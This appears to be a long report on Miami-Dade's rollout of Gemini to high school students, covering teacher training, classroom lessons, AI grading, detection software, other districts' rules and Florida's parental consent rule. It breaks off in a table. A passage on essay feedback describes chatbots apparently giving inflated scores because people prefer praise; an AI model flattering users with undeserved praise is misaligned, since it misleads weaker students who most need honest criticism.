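Miami-Dade's staff began training on chatbots before students could log in to Gemini. The training was voluntary, and at most about 6% of the district's teachers had taken part when high schools started their trials in the spring of 2025. Public accounts of what happened in class mainly describe a few lessons at one school, Southwest Miami Senior High.

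### The AI Institute

Jeannette Tejeda, who had helped test the chatbots, and her colleague Susan Leyva-Bostick created the district's training program, the AI Institute. They began by asking staff where they were struggling. Employees applied for a limited number of places and attended live sessions on Google Meet. Those who met all the requirements earned a microcredential, a small certificate that only the district issues. Tejeda and Leyva-Bostick never shared recordings, to keep the training exclusive. They described the program in January 2025 at FETC, an education technology conference in Orlando, and EdTech Magazine covered their talk in *FETC 2025* (2025).

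Places in the training were deliberately limited. Leyva-Bostick reasoned that people want to join any club that has not let them in, EdTech Magazine reported. The trainers said this worked, with employees begging to join the next group and those who had finished taking the lessons back to their schools.

Teachers who compete for a place are probably more likely to use the training than those whose principals order them to attend, but this way of recruiting favors enthusiasts. Teachers who distrust chatbots or have no time for extra classes are unlikely to apply, and their students got Gemini anyway. Withholding the recordings made some sense when the institute served early adopters, but it is harder to defend now that every high school has the chatbot.

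By the spring of 2025 the institute was offering dozens of live online sessions, including one titled "Transform your lesson planning with AI!", according to the New York Times article that WLRN republished. The Times also described an introductory session that Tejeda taught to about a dozen educators. She briefly explained how chatbots generate text and warned that they could produce biased replies, put privacy at risk and make things up. She urged the teachers to read anything a chatbot wrote closely before showing it to children, saying the teacher has "to be that final barrier."

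In the practical part of the lesson, Tejeda showed the teachers how to write prompts with detailed criteria, such as a request for a 10-question math quiz for fifth graders with two-digit division problems. If a teacher asks only for "a math quiz," the result may be for the wrong grade, on the wrong topic or the wrong length. The division quiz is a good first exercise because a teacher can check all ten answers in a few minutes.

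Tejeda's rule works well for a quiz, which the teacher reads before the class does, but not for a student's own conversation with Gemini, where the student sees each reply first and the teacher may never see it. High school teachers therefore also needed to learn how to plan lessons around replies they could not check in advance. The institute may have covered this in its course on teaching writing with language models, but the Times gave only the course's title.

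Principals also got some training at a 2025 district conference. A Google employee gave the principals' keynote, and district staff ran sessions on Gemini 2.5 and NotebookLM, according to the district's *Synergy XII Session Agenda*. Daniel Mateo, who led the district's AI program, introduced an AI assistant for school administrators.

### How many teachers the training reached

| Date | Training | Number of people |
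|---|---|---|
| By January 2025 | Early AI Institute groups | 200 employees, then 100 support staff, later nearly 450 in one session |
| By May 2025 | District AI training, total | More than 1,000 educators |
| By October 2025 | Google's AI Essentials | "Thousands" of students and faculty combined |
| October 2025 | Google's Generative AI for Educators | Offered to all 18,000 teachers |
| August 2026 | Pearson's AI course | Nearly 200 teachers |

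The 6% figure (1,000 of 17,000 teachers) is probably too high, because the institute was open to all employees. If the 1,000 includes the 100 support staff, the share of teachers trained falls to about 5%. The 17,000 include teachers of every grade from kindergarten up. Nobody has published how many high school teachers had any training when their students got Gemini, which is the number that matters most for the rollout.

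Later figures are incomplete. Gomes did not say how many teachers had finished Generative AI for Educators, the online course Google offered to all of them, or the extra training from its Gemini Academy. The "thousands" who had taken AI Essentials, another Google course, include students.

An online course has a clear advantage over the institute because it never runs out of places. But the partnership may not have been necessary to get it. *Google Offers Free AI Training to 6 Million US Educators* (Jungco, 2026) reported that in February 2026 Google offered free AI training to all six million schoolteachers and higher education faculty in the country.

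A supplier's course is also likely to focus on what its product does well. Matt Miller, an Indiana Spanish teacher who writes books about AI for teachers, said of training by AI companies that "it all sort of funnels back to their product," according to The 74's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech's bottom line?* A teacher deciding whether an assignment should involve a chatbot at all needs advice from somebody else. Tejeda, who had spent months trying to get Gemini and its competitors to give responses they shouldn't, was better placed than Google to offer it.

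Pearson, an education company, trained its group on August 7, 2026, just before the new school year. The course covered classroom uses, prompting, privacy and ethics, and the teachers were to take certification exams in the fall, according to Pearson (2026). If none of them had trained before, they would bring the known number of trained teachers to about 1,200, or 7% of teachers. The actual number is probably higher, since this count excludes Google's courses and any institute groups after spring 2025.

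Some training happened outside the district's programs. Teachers from two Miami-Dade high schools praised an August 2025 workshop on teaching AI in comments published by Florida International University (FIU, 2025). One said it had given him the confidence to teach the subject in grades 9 to 12. The university called such testimonials the best measure of the workshop's effectiveness, but a test of what the teachers could do afterwards would have been better. A teacher at Barbara Goleman Senior High wrote a workshop packet for colleagues, *AI Tools for Teachers 2025* (Gant, 2025). Informal help like this may reach people who would never apply to an institute, though it is hard to count.

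The district may have better numbers. FETC's *Strategies for AI Integration* (2025) lists a second session by Tejeda and Leyva-Bostick at the same conference, on how the district was monitoring its AI program and collecting data on it. Mateo spoke about teacher training there a year later, in FETC's *From Awareness to Expertise* (2026). Neither listing includes results.

In a conversation published by CodeAI, *The Urgent Need for Teacher Training*, Roberto Alonso, the board member behind the district's AI guidance, complained that training lacks money. He warned against policies that are "unfunded and turn into failures" and asked the state and federal governments to pay for training. CodeAI has worked with the district on computer science courses and has an interest in such funding, but the low share of trained teachers supports Alonso's point.

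### Preparing lessons

Teachers can use a chatbot without involving students. Six in 10 US teachers say they use AI in their work, most often for basic lesson plans and administrative tasks, according to a survey reported by Education Week (2026).

Mariely Sanchez, a fourth-grade teacher in Miami, used a chatbot nearly every day in the 2024–25 school year. She started each morning by having it go through Florida's academic standards and write reading passages for her class, along with multiple-choice and short-answer quizzes on them. She chose difficult standards that her students needed to practice. The 74 reported that Miami-Dade's teachers could use ChatGPT and Copilot as well as Gemini, a wider choice than their students had.

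Tejeda's rule suits this kind of work, because Sanchez could read each passage before her students did and throw away the bad ones. But teachers may check less carefully after a few months of mostly good results, especially if they turned to the chatbot to save time. According to Google, high school students were also using Gemini to make their own study materials, which a teacher might never see.

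### An imitation of President Kennedy

One morning in April 2025, Tracy Lowd had her 11th graders at Southwest Miami Senior High tell Gemini to act like President Kennedy and ask it what the New Frontier was. The two dozen students had already read about Kennedy and discussed the economic and social policies of the New Frontier. Gemini replied with several paragraphs in roughly his style, including the phrase "my fellow Americans."

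Lowd then asked the class whether the imitation accurately reflected the Kennedy speeches they had studied. The students called the results "awkward" and "weird" but found them credible. "It did a very good job of impersonating JFK," said Ashley Acedo, who was 17.

Lowd had taught the history first, so her students could check Gemini's text against real speeches. A class that first learned about Kennedy from the chatbot would have had no basis for objecting to what it wrote.

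However, the verdicts that the Times reported were mostly about how the imitation sounded. Language models are especially good at imitating style, and a promise Kennedy never made is harder to spot than a clumsy phrase. Lowd could also have students underline every factual claim in the imitation and look for a speech or textbook page that supports it. That would take longer, but it would teach them to check the content as well as the style.

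### Reviewing an exam

Jessica Collazo, another teacher at the school, used two Google products to go over a recent exam. Her students reviewed the questions in a class notebook on NotebookLM, then used Guided Learning to work out why they had got an answer wrong. Meanwhile, Collazo moved around the room and helped individuals. This account comes from Google, one of whose employees visited the class in late October 2025.

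Collazo's students had already taken the exam, so they had little to gain from switching to the ordinary chatbot and asking for the answers. Wrong explanations were a bigger danger, because a student who has just missed a question is unlikely to notice an error in the chatbot's explanation of it. Collazo could correct the mistakes she saw, but she could not read every screen at once.

Google presented the lesson as a way for Collazo to give more students individual attention. That is plausible, but the post includes no data on whether the students did better on the next exam, and Google has little reason to publicize a lesson that went badly. On the same visit, the Google employee met a teacher who had never coded but had used Gemini to make a trivia game for her class. An Advanced Placement English teacher had built a Gem, a customized version of Gemini, to help students with argumentative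 essays.

### A paragraph about *Oedipus Rex*

Maria Chirino's 10th graders had been reading *Oedipus Rex*, the Greek tragedy about a man who tries to escape a prophecy and ends up fulfilling it. She asked them to write a paragraph on whether people have free will or are controlled by fate. Then, for the first time, she had the class ask Gemini for feedback on their writing.

Karen Valdeon, 16, argued for free will, writing that humans "make different choices that ..." of their lives. She pasted her paragraph into Gemini, followed by Chirino's grading standards, which gave points for qualities such as a clear argument and effective use of examples. Gemini could then compare the paragraph with those standards, much as Tejeda's details had shaped the math quiz.

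Gemini replied that the ideas flowed "pretty well," the thesis was clear and the examples were relevant. It gave the paragraph 5 points, a perfect score, and added, "I didn't notice any major errors in your writing."

Students who got suggestions could revise at once. Natasha Singer, who watched the class for the Times, told PBS in August 2026 that Gemini's comments were about the thesis, the examples and the concluding sentence. She called them "interim feedback" for students who might be stuck. The students then handed in their paragraphs to Chirino, who graded them herself and said she would also review Gemini's assessments.

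The main gain was faster feedback. Chirino said her students could rewrite their paragraphs right away instead of waiting "a day or two" for her comments. With Gemini, every student in her class could get comments in the same lesson, while they still remembered what they had been trying to argue. A teacher with 150 students who spends five minutes on each paragraph needs twelve and a half hours per assignment, so few teachers can comment on a first draft and then grade a second.

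Superintendent Jose Dotres told WLRN in 2025 that students should learn that "what you get from AI you have to make it yours." Chirino's students started with their own writing, which makes it much easier to do that, and it becomes difficult only if a student also asks Gemini to do the rewriting.

### If the score is too generous

Gemini gave Valdeon's paragraph a perfect score of 5 and found no major errors. The paragraph may well have deserved that score, but The Times did not report what Chirino gave it, so there is no way to tell. If Gemini was wrong, its feedback gave Valdeon no reason to revise a paragraph that needed work.

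Chatbots may grade generously, because developers train them partly on which replies people prefer, and people tend to like praise. Broad standards, such as having a clear argument, make this worse because almost any competent paragraph arguably meets them. Scores may also vary between attempts, so a student who gets a 3 can keep asking until they get a 5.

A generous score does the most harm to weak writers, who have the most to learn from honest criticism and are least able to see that the praise is undeserved. A student who gets a 5 from Gemini and then a 3 from Chirino may decide that grading is arbitrary or that Chirino is unfair. Gemini's score may also influence Chirino's unless she grades first.

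Scores can also be too low. A student might then replace an unusual argument with a safe one, and Chirino would never see the better draft.

A fair comparison of the chatbot's scores with a teacher's would report the average difference and how the chatbot did on the weakest work, as well as how often the two agree. Suppose a teacher gives five paragraphs scores of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 2, and a chatbot gives each of them a 5. The two are within one point of each other on four of the five paragraphs, an agreement rate of 80%. But the chatbot's scores are 1.2 points higher on average and do not separate good paragraphs from bad ones, and its one serious mistake is on the work of the student who most needed help.

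Chirino's lesson produced almost everything needed to compare Gemini's scores with a teacher's. But students could revise after Gemini scored their work, so Chirino did not always grade the version Gemini had scored. She would also need to grade the first drafts, without knowing Gemini's scores. If a few dozen teachers did this using the same standards, the district could learn how far to trust Gemini's scores, including for students who are still learning English.

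Gaines (2026) reported for NPR, in *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy*, that chatbots already give students feedback in some districts even though research on how AI can help them is extremely limited. Until there is more research, a teacher could keep the quick feedback and drop the score. Students could ask Gemini to identify the weakest sentence in the paragraph and explain the problem without fixing it. Some of that advice would still be wrong, but it would give students something to think about, and they wouldn't mistake it for a grade.

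### How typical the lessons were

Southwest Miami Senior High is an unusual school. It offers a college-level AI course, and it was one of two district high schools to open an AI magnet program in the 2024–25 school year, according to Yechivi (2025), in *Superintendents announce upgrades for 2025-26 school year in South Florida*. Its roughly 2,500 students are about 2.5% of those who now have access to Gemini.

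Lowd and Chirino let a newspaper reporter watch them, and Collazo let Google in, so the teachers were not a random sample even of that school. Their lessons show what a willing teacher can do with Gemini, but not what happens in an ordinary classroom across the county, where the teacher may never have opened it.

There appears to be no public, representative survey of the district's teachers or students. Planned lessons like these may be unusual nationally. In a survey by the research organization RAND, 80% of students said their teachers had never given them guidance on using AI for schoolwork, according to The Markup (2025). Miami-Dade may be doing better than the national figure, because it chose a chatbot for all its high schools and trained some of the staff. In July 2025 the district was planning to audit the effectiveness and impact of its AI tools, Yechivi reported, but no results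 appear to be public.

### What teachers, students and the local paper thought

Chirino was skeptical at first because she expected students to have the chatbot write their paragraphs. She changed her mind after trying the exercise with a 12th-grade literature class, whose students liked getting instant feedback.

Their enthusiasm is encouraging, but it does not really resolve her original concern. Students can enjoy quick feedback and still use Gemini to write their next assignment, particularly if they do it at home, as with a weekend essay. Chirino's lesson reduced that risk because the students worked in class and she graded the results herself.

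Sanchez was more enthusiastic but had some reservations. She spent the summer of 2025 learning about AI and its ethics and helping colleagues do the same. "It's here to stay," she told The 74, "but we want to make sure we use it the right way."

Few student opinions have been published. They consist of a few words about a simulated President Kennedy, Acedo's praise for it, and Chirino's report that her seniors liked the feedback. These accounts include no students who dislike or ignore Gemini. Alonso has described one student with a real grievance, whose teacher lowered the student's grade for using AI even though the teacher's own course materials were AI-generated. He did not identify the school. He concluded that teachers need training in talking openly with students about using AI ethically.

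The strongest local criticism came from the Miami Herald's editorial board. Its undated editorial *Florida lawmakers*, which seems to be from the fall of 2025, called AI in Miami-Dade's classrooms "both exciting and troubling." The board worried about students' critical thinking and about giving technology too much power at teachers' expense. It wanted the state to regulate AI in schools instead of leaving each county to set its own standards.

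The board did not oppose teaching with AI, and it called teaching students about the technology "the only responsible path." It took its classroom examples from the Times but changed one, writing that teachers were experimenting with AI tools "to grade essays." Chirino had Gemini comment on drafts but did the grading herself. The board's fear that technology will displace teachers applies much more to AI grading than to what Chirino did.

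### United Teachers of Dade and the national unions

United Teachers of Dade, the largest teachers' union in Florida, represents more than 25,000 educators and school staff, according to the Miami Herald. The union has made no known public statement on Gemini. This could mean that members are content, or only that pay and staffing have mattered more to them.

The union has ties to both national teachers' unions, the National Education Association (NEA) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). The title of its contract, *Miami-Dade County School Board and United Teachers of Dade* (2003), lists both. The national unions' positions show what the local union might ask for, but are not evidence of what Miami teachers think.

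*NEA Approves AI Guidance, But It's Vital for Educators to Tread Carefully* (Schultz, 2024) reported that the NEA's delegates approved a policy statement on AI in classrooms in July 2024. A year later, the AFT announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training center in New York, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy aims to train 400,000 educators, one in 10 US teachers, over five years. It is free for all 1.8 million AFT members, according to Education International's *United States* (2025).

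Critics immediately questioned the source of the money. Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, called the academy less a school than "a storefront." Rob Weil, the AFT's director of research, replied that AI developers could take part only if they accepted that the training would not favor particular products. When Singer later sat in on one of the AFT's workshops, she found it useful but very focused on tools, and it did not cover the hard questions students would need to ask to think critically about AI.

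In May 2026 the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, called for limits on students' use of AI, but said, "I am not calling for a ban on AI." She wanted elementary schools to stop using AI that interacts with students, companion chatbots to be off limits to anyone under 16, and secondary students to use AI only under a teacher's supervision (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*).

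This was a sharp change of emphasis, but a union can consistently want its members to understand chatbots and object to children using them alone. Weingarten also said the companies had kept their promise not to influence the training, although they had been slower to accept the academy's standards on safety and privacy.

The supervision rule would have allowed all three lessons at Southwest Miami Senior High, since Lowd, Chirino and Collazo were in the room. It would rule out the use Mateo hoped for, a student getting calculus help late at night when no teacher is available, and probably also SAT practice with Gemini at home. Miami-Dade gave students accounts they can use without a teacher, so adopting the AFT's position would mean changing the rollout.

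Teachers' contracts are another way for a union to influence how schools use AI. By the summer of 2025, only a handful of districts had begun to address AI in their contracts, according to Education Week (2025). In Orange County, Florida, negotiations faltered that summer partly over issues such as whether AI could replace teachers, overrule their judgment or evaluate their work. In Miami-Dade, a smaller issue is workload. Tejeda told teachers to check whatever a chatbot produced for their students, and Chirino planned to review Gemini's assessments on top of grading the paragraphs. Chirino chose to do the extra work, but a contract could determine whether the district may require it of all teachers and whether they get time for it.

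## District rules on when students may use AI

Miami-Dade's high school students had Gemini before the district had a formal framework for its use. Many districts were in a similar position. In a February 2024 survey of 924 teachers, nearly 80% said their districts had no clear AI policy, according to slides in the Florida Senate's *Committee Meeting Expanded Agenda* (2025). A school board member in Orange County, in the Orlando area, said writing AI rules was "like building a plane while flying," according to ClickOrlando's *AI in Central Florida classrooms* (2026).

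### Access first or rules first

The main argument for giving students access before setting rules is that they were already using chatbots. Rules written before anyone has taught with a chatbot are also partly guesswork, and staff could learn from the spring trials which questions came up. Waiting for rules might have taken a long time, since the board still had no framework 17 months after it first asked for a policy review.

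If students already used chatbots at home, they needed rules before the district introduced Gemini. The district could have written a rule on essays without choosing a product, because the same rule can cover ChatGPT on a student's phone and Gemini on a school laptop. Until it did, different teachers could treat two students differently for doing the same thing, and neither student could cite a district standard.

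Pasco County, near Tampa, took the opposite approach by drafting rules before opening AI to its high schools. *Pasco schools outline AI rules before unlocking program for students* (Solochek, 2025) reports that the district let some schools try AI on a small scale, published draft guidelines in November 2025 and planned to unlock Microsoft's Copilot for high schools that December. Superintendent John Legg said students had told him, "We would play by the rules if someone gave us the rules." Pasco's order seems better because small trials can inform the rules without exposing every high school student to confusion about what is allowed.

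### The rules Miami-Dade already had

Miami-Dade had some rules on AI in its technology policies. The Miami-Dade County School Board's *Proposed Amendments to School Board Policies 5500, Student Conduct and Discipline* (2025) includes the text of those policies as of July 2025. The amendments were mainly about phones and discipline, and the AI provisions were probably older, because Mary Blanco's item on AI companions had cited the same policies in February.

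The policies prohibit "inappropriate use" of AI, which they define as any use of district technology that conflicts with the district's goals, policies or educational mission. A student would struggle to tell from this definition whether Gemini may suggest a thesis. The definition also seems not to cover using a chatbot on a home computer, though students must cite their sources in all their work.

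Students may not create deepfakes unless a teacher or administrator authorizes it for a legitimate district purpose. The definition of a deepfake covers only audio and visual content, so Tracy Lowd's class did not need special permission for its written imitation of President Kennedy. A fake recording of his voice would probably require authorization.

### The board item of August 2025

Roberto Alonso's item directed the superintendent to do four things:

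- develop districtwide guidance on AI in student learning, including a tiered framework (a scale from no use to full use) that teachers can apply to assignments
- review the district's procedures and rules, and recommend any changes needed to define acceptable use, make penalties consistent and update the language on discipline
- create resources that explain the district's expectations to families and students
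- report back with proposed guidance at a committee meeting on October 1, 2025

Eight of the nine board members, including Alonso, sponsored the item, according to the Miami-Dade County School Board's *Excerpts from Unofficial Minutes of August 12, 2025, School Board Meeting* (2025). Five others had co-sponsored it before the meeting, and two more did so at the meeting.

Alonso argued in the item that AI causes problems "particularly when students and families lack clarity about what is permitted." He added that responsible use could help students question what they read and form their own conclusions. At the meeting, WLRN reported, he said the district had to "move at the same speed as AI" and set clear expectations for use in class "and even at home."

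The first of these arguments is the strongest because it holds whether or not chatbots help students learn. Even a teacher who wants no AI use needs a way to tell the class. The call for speed is less persuasive because it came after high schools had already started using Gemini.

### What happened next

Neither the October 2025 report nor the finished guidance appears to be public, and no list of Miami-Dade's tiers has been found. A Florida Senate committee's agenda for October 15, two weeks after the report was due, listed Miami-Dade, Hillsborough and Pinellas counties for a panel on AI in schools. The committee's packet contains slides from Hillsborough and Pinellas but none from Miami-Dade.

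In September 2026 the Miami-Dade County School Board considered *Proposed Amendments to School Board Policies 7540.02, Digital Applications and Services* (2026), but the summary of those changes is about social media accounts, not students' use of AI.

Miami-Dade may still have guidance on student AI use, because the board's technology policy lets the superintendent write AI procedures. Staff could have sent principals a scale for student AI use without another board vote. That would be enough for teachers, but not for a parent who wants to know whether a child broke a rule. Under the Florida Department of Education's new rule, *Internet Safety Policy*, the district must cover AI instructional tools in its policies by July 1, 2027.

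### Hillsborough County's five levels

Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa, has published a scale of the kind Alonso asked for. The district formed an AI council in 2024, surveyed students and staff, adopted a board policy in June 2025 and released a guide that summer. Its slides for the Florida Senate describe five levels:

1. **No AI.** Students do the whole assignment themselves.
2. **AI Planning.** They may use AI for research, ideas and planning, and the final work should show how they developed those ideas.
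3. **AI Collaboration.** They may also get help with drafting or refining, but they must evaluate and change what the AI produces.
4. **Full AI.** They may use AI throughout, and the point is to direct it well while thinking critically.
5. **AI Exploration.** They use AI creatively to solve a problem, perhaps designing new approaches with the teacher or classmates.

Hillsborough also tells students to verify every AI response and tells teachers to have students document their prompts. It recommends writing a draft without AI and using AI only to edit it.

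The table shows how a Miami teacher might use these levels for an essay on whether Kennedy's New Frontier achieved its goals. The details are illustrations, not either district's rules.

| Level | What the student may ask Gemini | What the student must disclose | What would be misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Nothing | Nothing | Asking for an outline, or any other use |
| 2. AI Planning | "What were the main New Frontier programs, and which ones did Congress reject?" | The prompts, and which ideas came from Gemini | Putting Gemini's sentences in the essay |
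| 3. AI Collaboration | "Draft a paragraph on the Peace Corps," or "Which of my paragraphs is weakest?" | Gemini's text beside the student's revision | Handing in Gemini's paragraph unchanged as the student's own |
| 4. Full AI | "Write the essay, then give me the best objections to it" | The whole conversation, and what the student checked, changed or rejected | Hiding part of the conversation, or claiming to have checked sources without opening them |
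| 5. AI Exploration | "Play Kennedy and answer my classmates' questions about your record" | The instructions, the replies and each student's part in the work | Inventing replies, or making a fake recording of Kennedy without permission |

The level has to appear on the assignment itself because the same request to Gemini can be allowed on one assignment and misconduct on another. The number alone may not be enough to show what is allowed. Maria Chirino had students write a paragraph and then ask Gemini for feedback, which seems to belong at level 3 because it helps to refine the work. But level 3 also allows Gemini to draft text, which Chirino did not want. A teacher with a similar assignment could write "Level 3, feedback only."

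A scale also needs a default for teachers who never mention AI, and there may be many, since few had taken the district's training. In Arizona, the Dysart Unified School District's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* make every assignment in grades 5 to 12 a "red light" unless the teacher chooses otherwise, which means that using AI on it is academic dishonesty. Orange County now requires students to get a teacher's approval before using AI on the district's platforms, according to WFTV's *Students face new AI rules at Central Florida schools* (2026).

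A rule that students may not use AI without permission is clear, but it would forbid the late-night calculus help that Daniel Mateo wanted from Gemini. Miami-Dade could avoid this by letting students ask AI to explain a topic at any time while requiring permission to use it on graded work.

### Why detection software is weak evidence

Conventional plagiarism software finds matching text and shows the teacher where it came from. A chatbot usually writes new sentences, so there may be no original to find. Software that claims to detect AI writing looks for patterns, such as unusually predictable wording, and estimates how likely it is that a chatbot wrote the text. But some students also write predictably, and the teacher has no source text to compare the essay with.

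Even a fairly accurate AI detector can wrongly flag many students. Suppose chatbots wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 80% of those and 2% of the essays students wrote themselves. It will flag 80 chatbot essays and 18 student essays, so about one flag in five will be wrong. If chatbots wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector will flag 16 of them and about 20 student essays, so more than half the flags will be wrong.

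These rates are hypothetical. No error rates for Miami-Dade students' essays appear to be public, and it is unclear whether the district's schools use detectors. A detector company's figures would be only a rough guide, because accuracy can vary with the length of the essay, the chatbot used and how much the student edits the text.

TeachAI, which publishes guidance for schools, warns that plagiarism-detection tools can be biased against people who are not native English speakers. This bias puts some students at higher risk of a false accusation, a serious concern in Miami, where many students are still learning English.

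A tiered framework makes detectors even less useful. On a level 3 assignment, a student may have used Gemini to draft some of the text with the teacher's permission. A detector cannot show whether the student revised that text enough or disclosed it.

Drafts are better evidence. A word processor's version history can show whether an essay grew over several evenings or 900 words appeared at once. Text that appears suddenly is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove cheating, because the student may have written it in another program. A student can also defeat the check by slowly retyping a chatbot's answer.

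The teacher can then ask the student about the essay. For the New Frontier assignment, that might mean asking why the student chose the Peace Corps as an example, or what evidence would weaken the conclusion. A student who wrote the essay should usually have something to say. Shy students and those learning English may struggle, so it is fairer to let them use their notes and take their time. A student who memorized a chatbot's argument might also do well, but would have learned something about Kennedy in the process.

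School administrators can also search students' Gemini conversations, and under the district's policy, students should not expect privacy in files on its technology. A saved request for a complete essay would be much stronger evidence than a detector's score, but the search would not show whether a student used ChatGPT on a phone. When an essay must be the student's own work, it is simpler to have students write it in class.

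### Palm Beach County

Palm Beach County adopted a formal AI policy on April 15, 2026, that took effect immediately. Teachers may limit or prohibit AI on any assignment, and students who use it for schoolwork must acknowledge it as the teacher directs (Washington, 2026, *Palm Beach County schools adopt limits for artificial intelligence use*). Students may not use AI on district-required, state or other standardized tests, including Advanced Placement exams, without a documented exception.

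The district based its penalties on existing rules. Academic dishonesty can bring a zero on the assignment and a notice to parents, and repeat violations can lead to suspension. The policy also prohibits using deepfakes to misrepresent people.

The rules also limit staff, who may not rely solely on AI for decisions that could significantly affect a student's life, such as report card grades or discipline, because AI programs vary in accuracy. This seems to rule out punishing a student based only on an AI detector's score, and Miami-Dade would do well to copy the rule.

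Washington does not describe a common scale like Hillsborough's. Letting each teacher decide allows the rules to fit the subject, but a student with six teachers may have to learn six sets of rules. Miami-Dade's tiers were supposed to solve that problem by giving all teachers the same terms to choose from.

### Chicago

Chicago's school district decided that it was not ready to give high school students Gemini in their Google Classroom accounts for the 2026–27 school year. Teachers learned of the decision in August 2026, the week before classes began. Officials said they had made it in May, after the district's AI committees questioned its readiness and teachers at three schools tried the chatbot, Eng reported.

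Illinois Families for Public Schools, a nonprofit that had urged parents to write to the district, welcomed the "rapid reversal" and suggested that the group had played a part. If officials did decide in May, the campaign could not have been the cause, because it began only about two weeks before the news. The group also wanted the district to pause generative AI use for three years.

Chicago has not ruled out the chatbot and plans to work with individual schools on rollouts that suit their needs. The district can then end a disappointing trial without affecting most students, though students at schools that show no interest may miss out. Miami-Dade, by contrast, expanded from trials to every high school within months.

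### New York City

New York City has the strictest rules of the three. For the 2026–27 school year, New York City Public Schools does not allow students in preschool through eighth grade to use generative AI, because it can interfere with the human interaction and hands-on learning that young children need. The district makes exceptions for assistive technology that students with disabilities require.

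The district allows high school students "limited, guided use" of AI. All must complete two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, privacy, bias and appropriate use. Students in career programs may use certain AI tools under a teacher's supervision. Otherwise, high schools can apply to join pilots of five products, none of which is Gemini, and each student may take part in only one pilot. The examples of expected use are brief, such as 20 minutes a week in class and "never homework" for Edia.

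The district said it wants high school students to learn to use AI safely for work while still doing their own thinking. It is developing a plan to evaluate the pilots. Its standard software review covers only privacy and security so far, but the district has promised to develop the ability to assess whether products help students learn.

Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade or to make decisions about students. The district also bars schools from accepting free software that would normally cost money. Such a rule would give officials a reason to scrutinize an offer of free chatbot access, but it is less clear whether it would cover a chatbot included in software a district already uses.

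New York's reasons for its rules are more persuasive for young children than for teenagers, and the rules differ most from Miami-Dade's in high school. A Miami student can use Gemini at home, even late at night, while a New York student may get a few short sessions a week with a product the district chose for a particular task. New York students lose some of the help a chatbot might offer, but the district has more control over how they use it, at least on school accounts.

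New York had started with something closer to a tiered framework. In March 2026 it issued "traffic-light" guidance that gave AI grading a red light, research a yellow and translation a green (Gould, 2026, *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model*). The stricter policy followed less than six months later. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that days before classes began, schools still did not know which products the policy covered. A coalition of students, parents, educators and experts is to recommend further policies in April 2027, so the rules may change again.

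## Florida's parental consent rule and what it requires of the district

On September 16, 2026, Florida's State Board of Education voted to require every school district to add AI to its internet safety policy (WLRN, *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges*, 2026). Miami-Dade must adopt and implement its version by July 1, 2027. From then on, a parent will have to opt a student in before the student uses an AI tool directly. The rule applies to both district and charter schools (Saunders, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*, 2026).

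The duties are in the proposed rule text attached to the Florida State Board of Education's *Approval of Amendment to Rule 6A-1.0957, Internet Safety Policy* (2026), whose one-sentence summary does not mention consent. WFTV's *Florida approves new AI rules for classrooms* (2026) describes an adopted rule that matches this text on the main points, including the notice, the opt-in, the alternative without AI and the ban on simulated companions. However, the proposal bars the use of student data to train "commercial AI models," while WFTV wrote "agentic models," which is probably a mistake.

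### From Senate Bill 482 to a state rule

Florida's legislators tried to regulate AI in schools first, through Senate Bill 482, the "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights." The bill was a priority of Governor Ron DeSantis and covered much more than education. Senators added the school provisions at its last committee stop, according to the Miami Herald's *DeSantis’ push for ‘AI Bill of Rights’ reaches Florida’s K-12 schools*.

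The bill would have created an opt-out system. Schools would have had to tell parents about a tool before giving students a login, and students could then have used it unless a parent objected. Public schools would have had to offer students whose parents objected a comparable alternative without penalty. Parents could also have reviewed their child's account activity.

Senator Erin Grall proposed a stricter version in the Florida Senate's *Senator Amendment, Bill No. CS for SB 482* (2026), which would have switched the bill from opt-out to opt-in and barred AI instructional tools entirely before sixth grade. A substitute apparently replaced the amendment on March 4, and the Senate passed the bill that day by 35 votes to 2. The law firm Rumberger Kirk's overview (2026) describes the bill as still opt-out, with exceptions to the limits for younger children.

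The bill then failed in the House, where its companion had been assigned to four committees, often a sign that leaders dislike a proposal. House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Miami Republican, told reporters that AI was a matter for the federal government and that he had "massive concerns" about the state's ability to regulate technology. By June, WGCU's *New requirement given to Florida's schools* (2026) had reported that the Legislature had failed to pass the measure and that the Department of Education would hold a workshop on its own rule.

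The department took its definition of an AI instructional tool almost word for word from the bill but narrowed it to generative AI. It also followed Grall on consent. Plasencia reports in *Florida Department of Education to hold online workshop on AI classroom guidelines* that an early draft would also have let parents limit their children's time on the tools. The version that went to the vote did not include that option.

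Waagmeester (2026) reported in *DeSantis administration moving to regulate AI from Pre-K to PhD* that the rule was not expected to need the Legislature's approval. A board appointed by the governor was therefore able to adopt a stricter form of consent than the Senate had passed, without needing a House vote.

### When a student needs permission

The rule covers generative AI that a school makes available to students for educational purposes, such as tutoring, practice, feedback or assignments. This includes Gemini and the SAT practice exams that students take in it. AI that does not interact with students is exempt, so Mariely Sanchez, the teacher who had a chatbot write reading passages for her fourth graders, could keep doing this without asking their parents.

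Parents have to opt in only if the student "will be directly using the tool." Tracy Lowd could probably still show her history class Gemini's imitation of President Kennedy without parental consent if she typed the prompt herself and projected the reply, though the district would have to notify parents that it had approved Gemini. Maria Chirino's lesson on *Oedipus Rex* would require consent because each student pasted a paragraph into Gemini. If Chirino pasted in the paragraphs for them, she would get around the consent requirement but would be sending Gemini the work of students whose parents had not agreed.

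The rule requires the notice to let parents opt their child in and to give information on an alternative for the child to use "if they do not opt them in." No separate sentence forbids use without permission, but a parent who never answers has not opted in, so an unreturned form has the same effect as a refusal.

The rule does not specify how long permission lasts, how a parent can withdraw it or whether one form can cover every subject. It also makes no exception for students who already have Gemini accounts or who have turned 18. Grall's amendment required permission only for minors, and federal privacy law transfers a parent's rights to education records to the student at 18, so an 18-year-old might reasonably expect to sign the form alone.

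### The other duties

| Duty | What Miami-Dade has, as far as is known | What it must add |
|---|---|---|
| Plain notice to parents | An email to high school parents about SAT practice | The tool's name, grades and subjects, how students interact with it, and how to object to its content |
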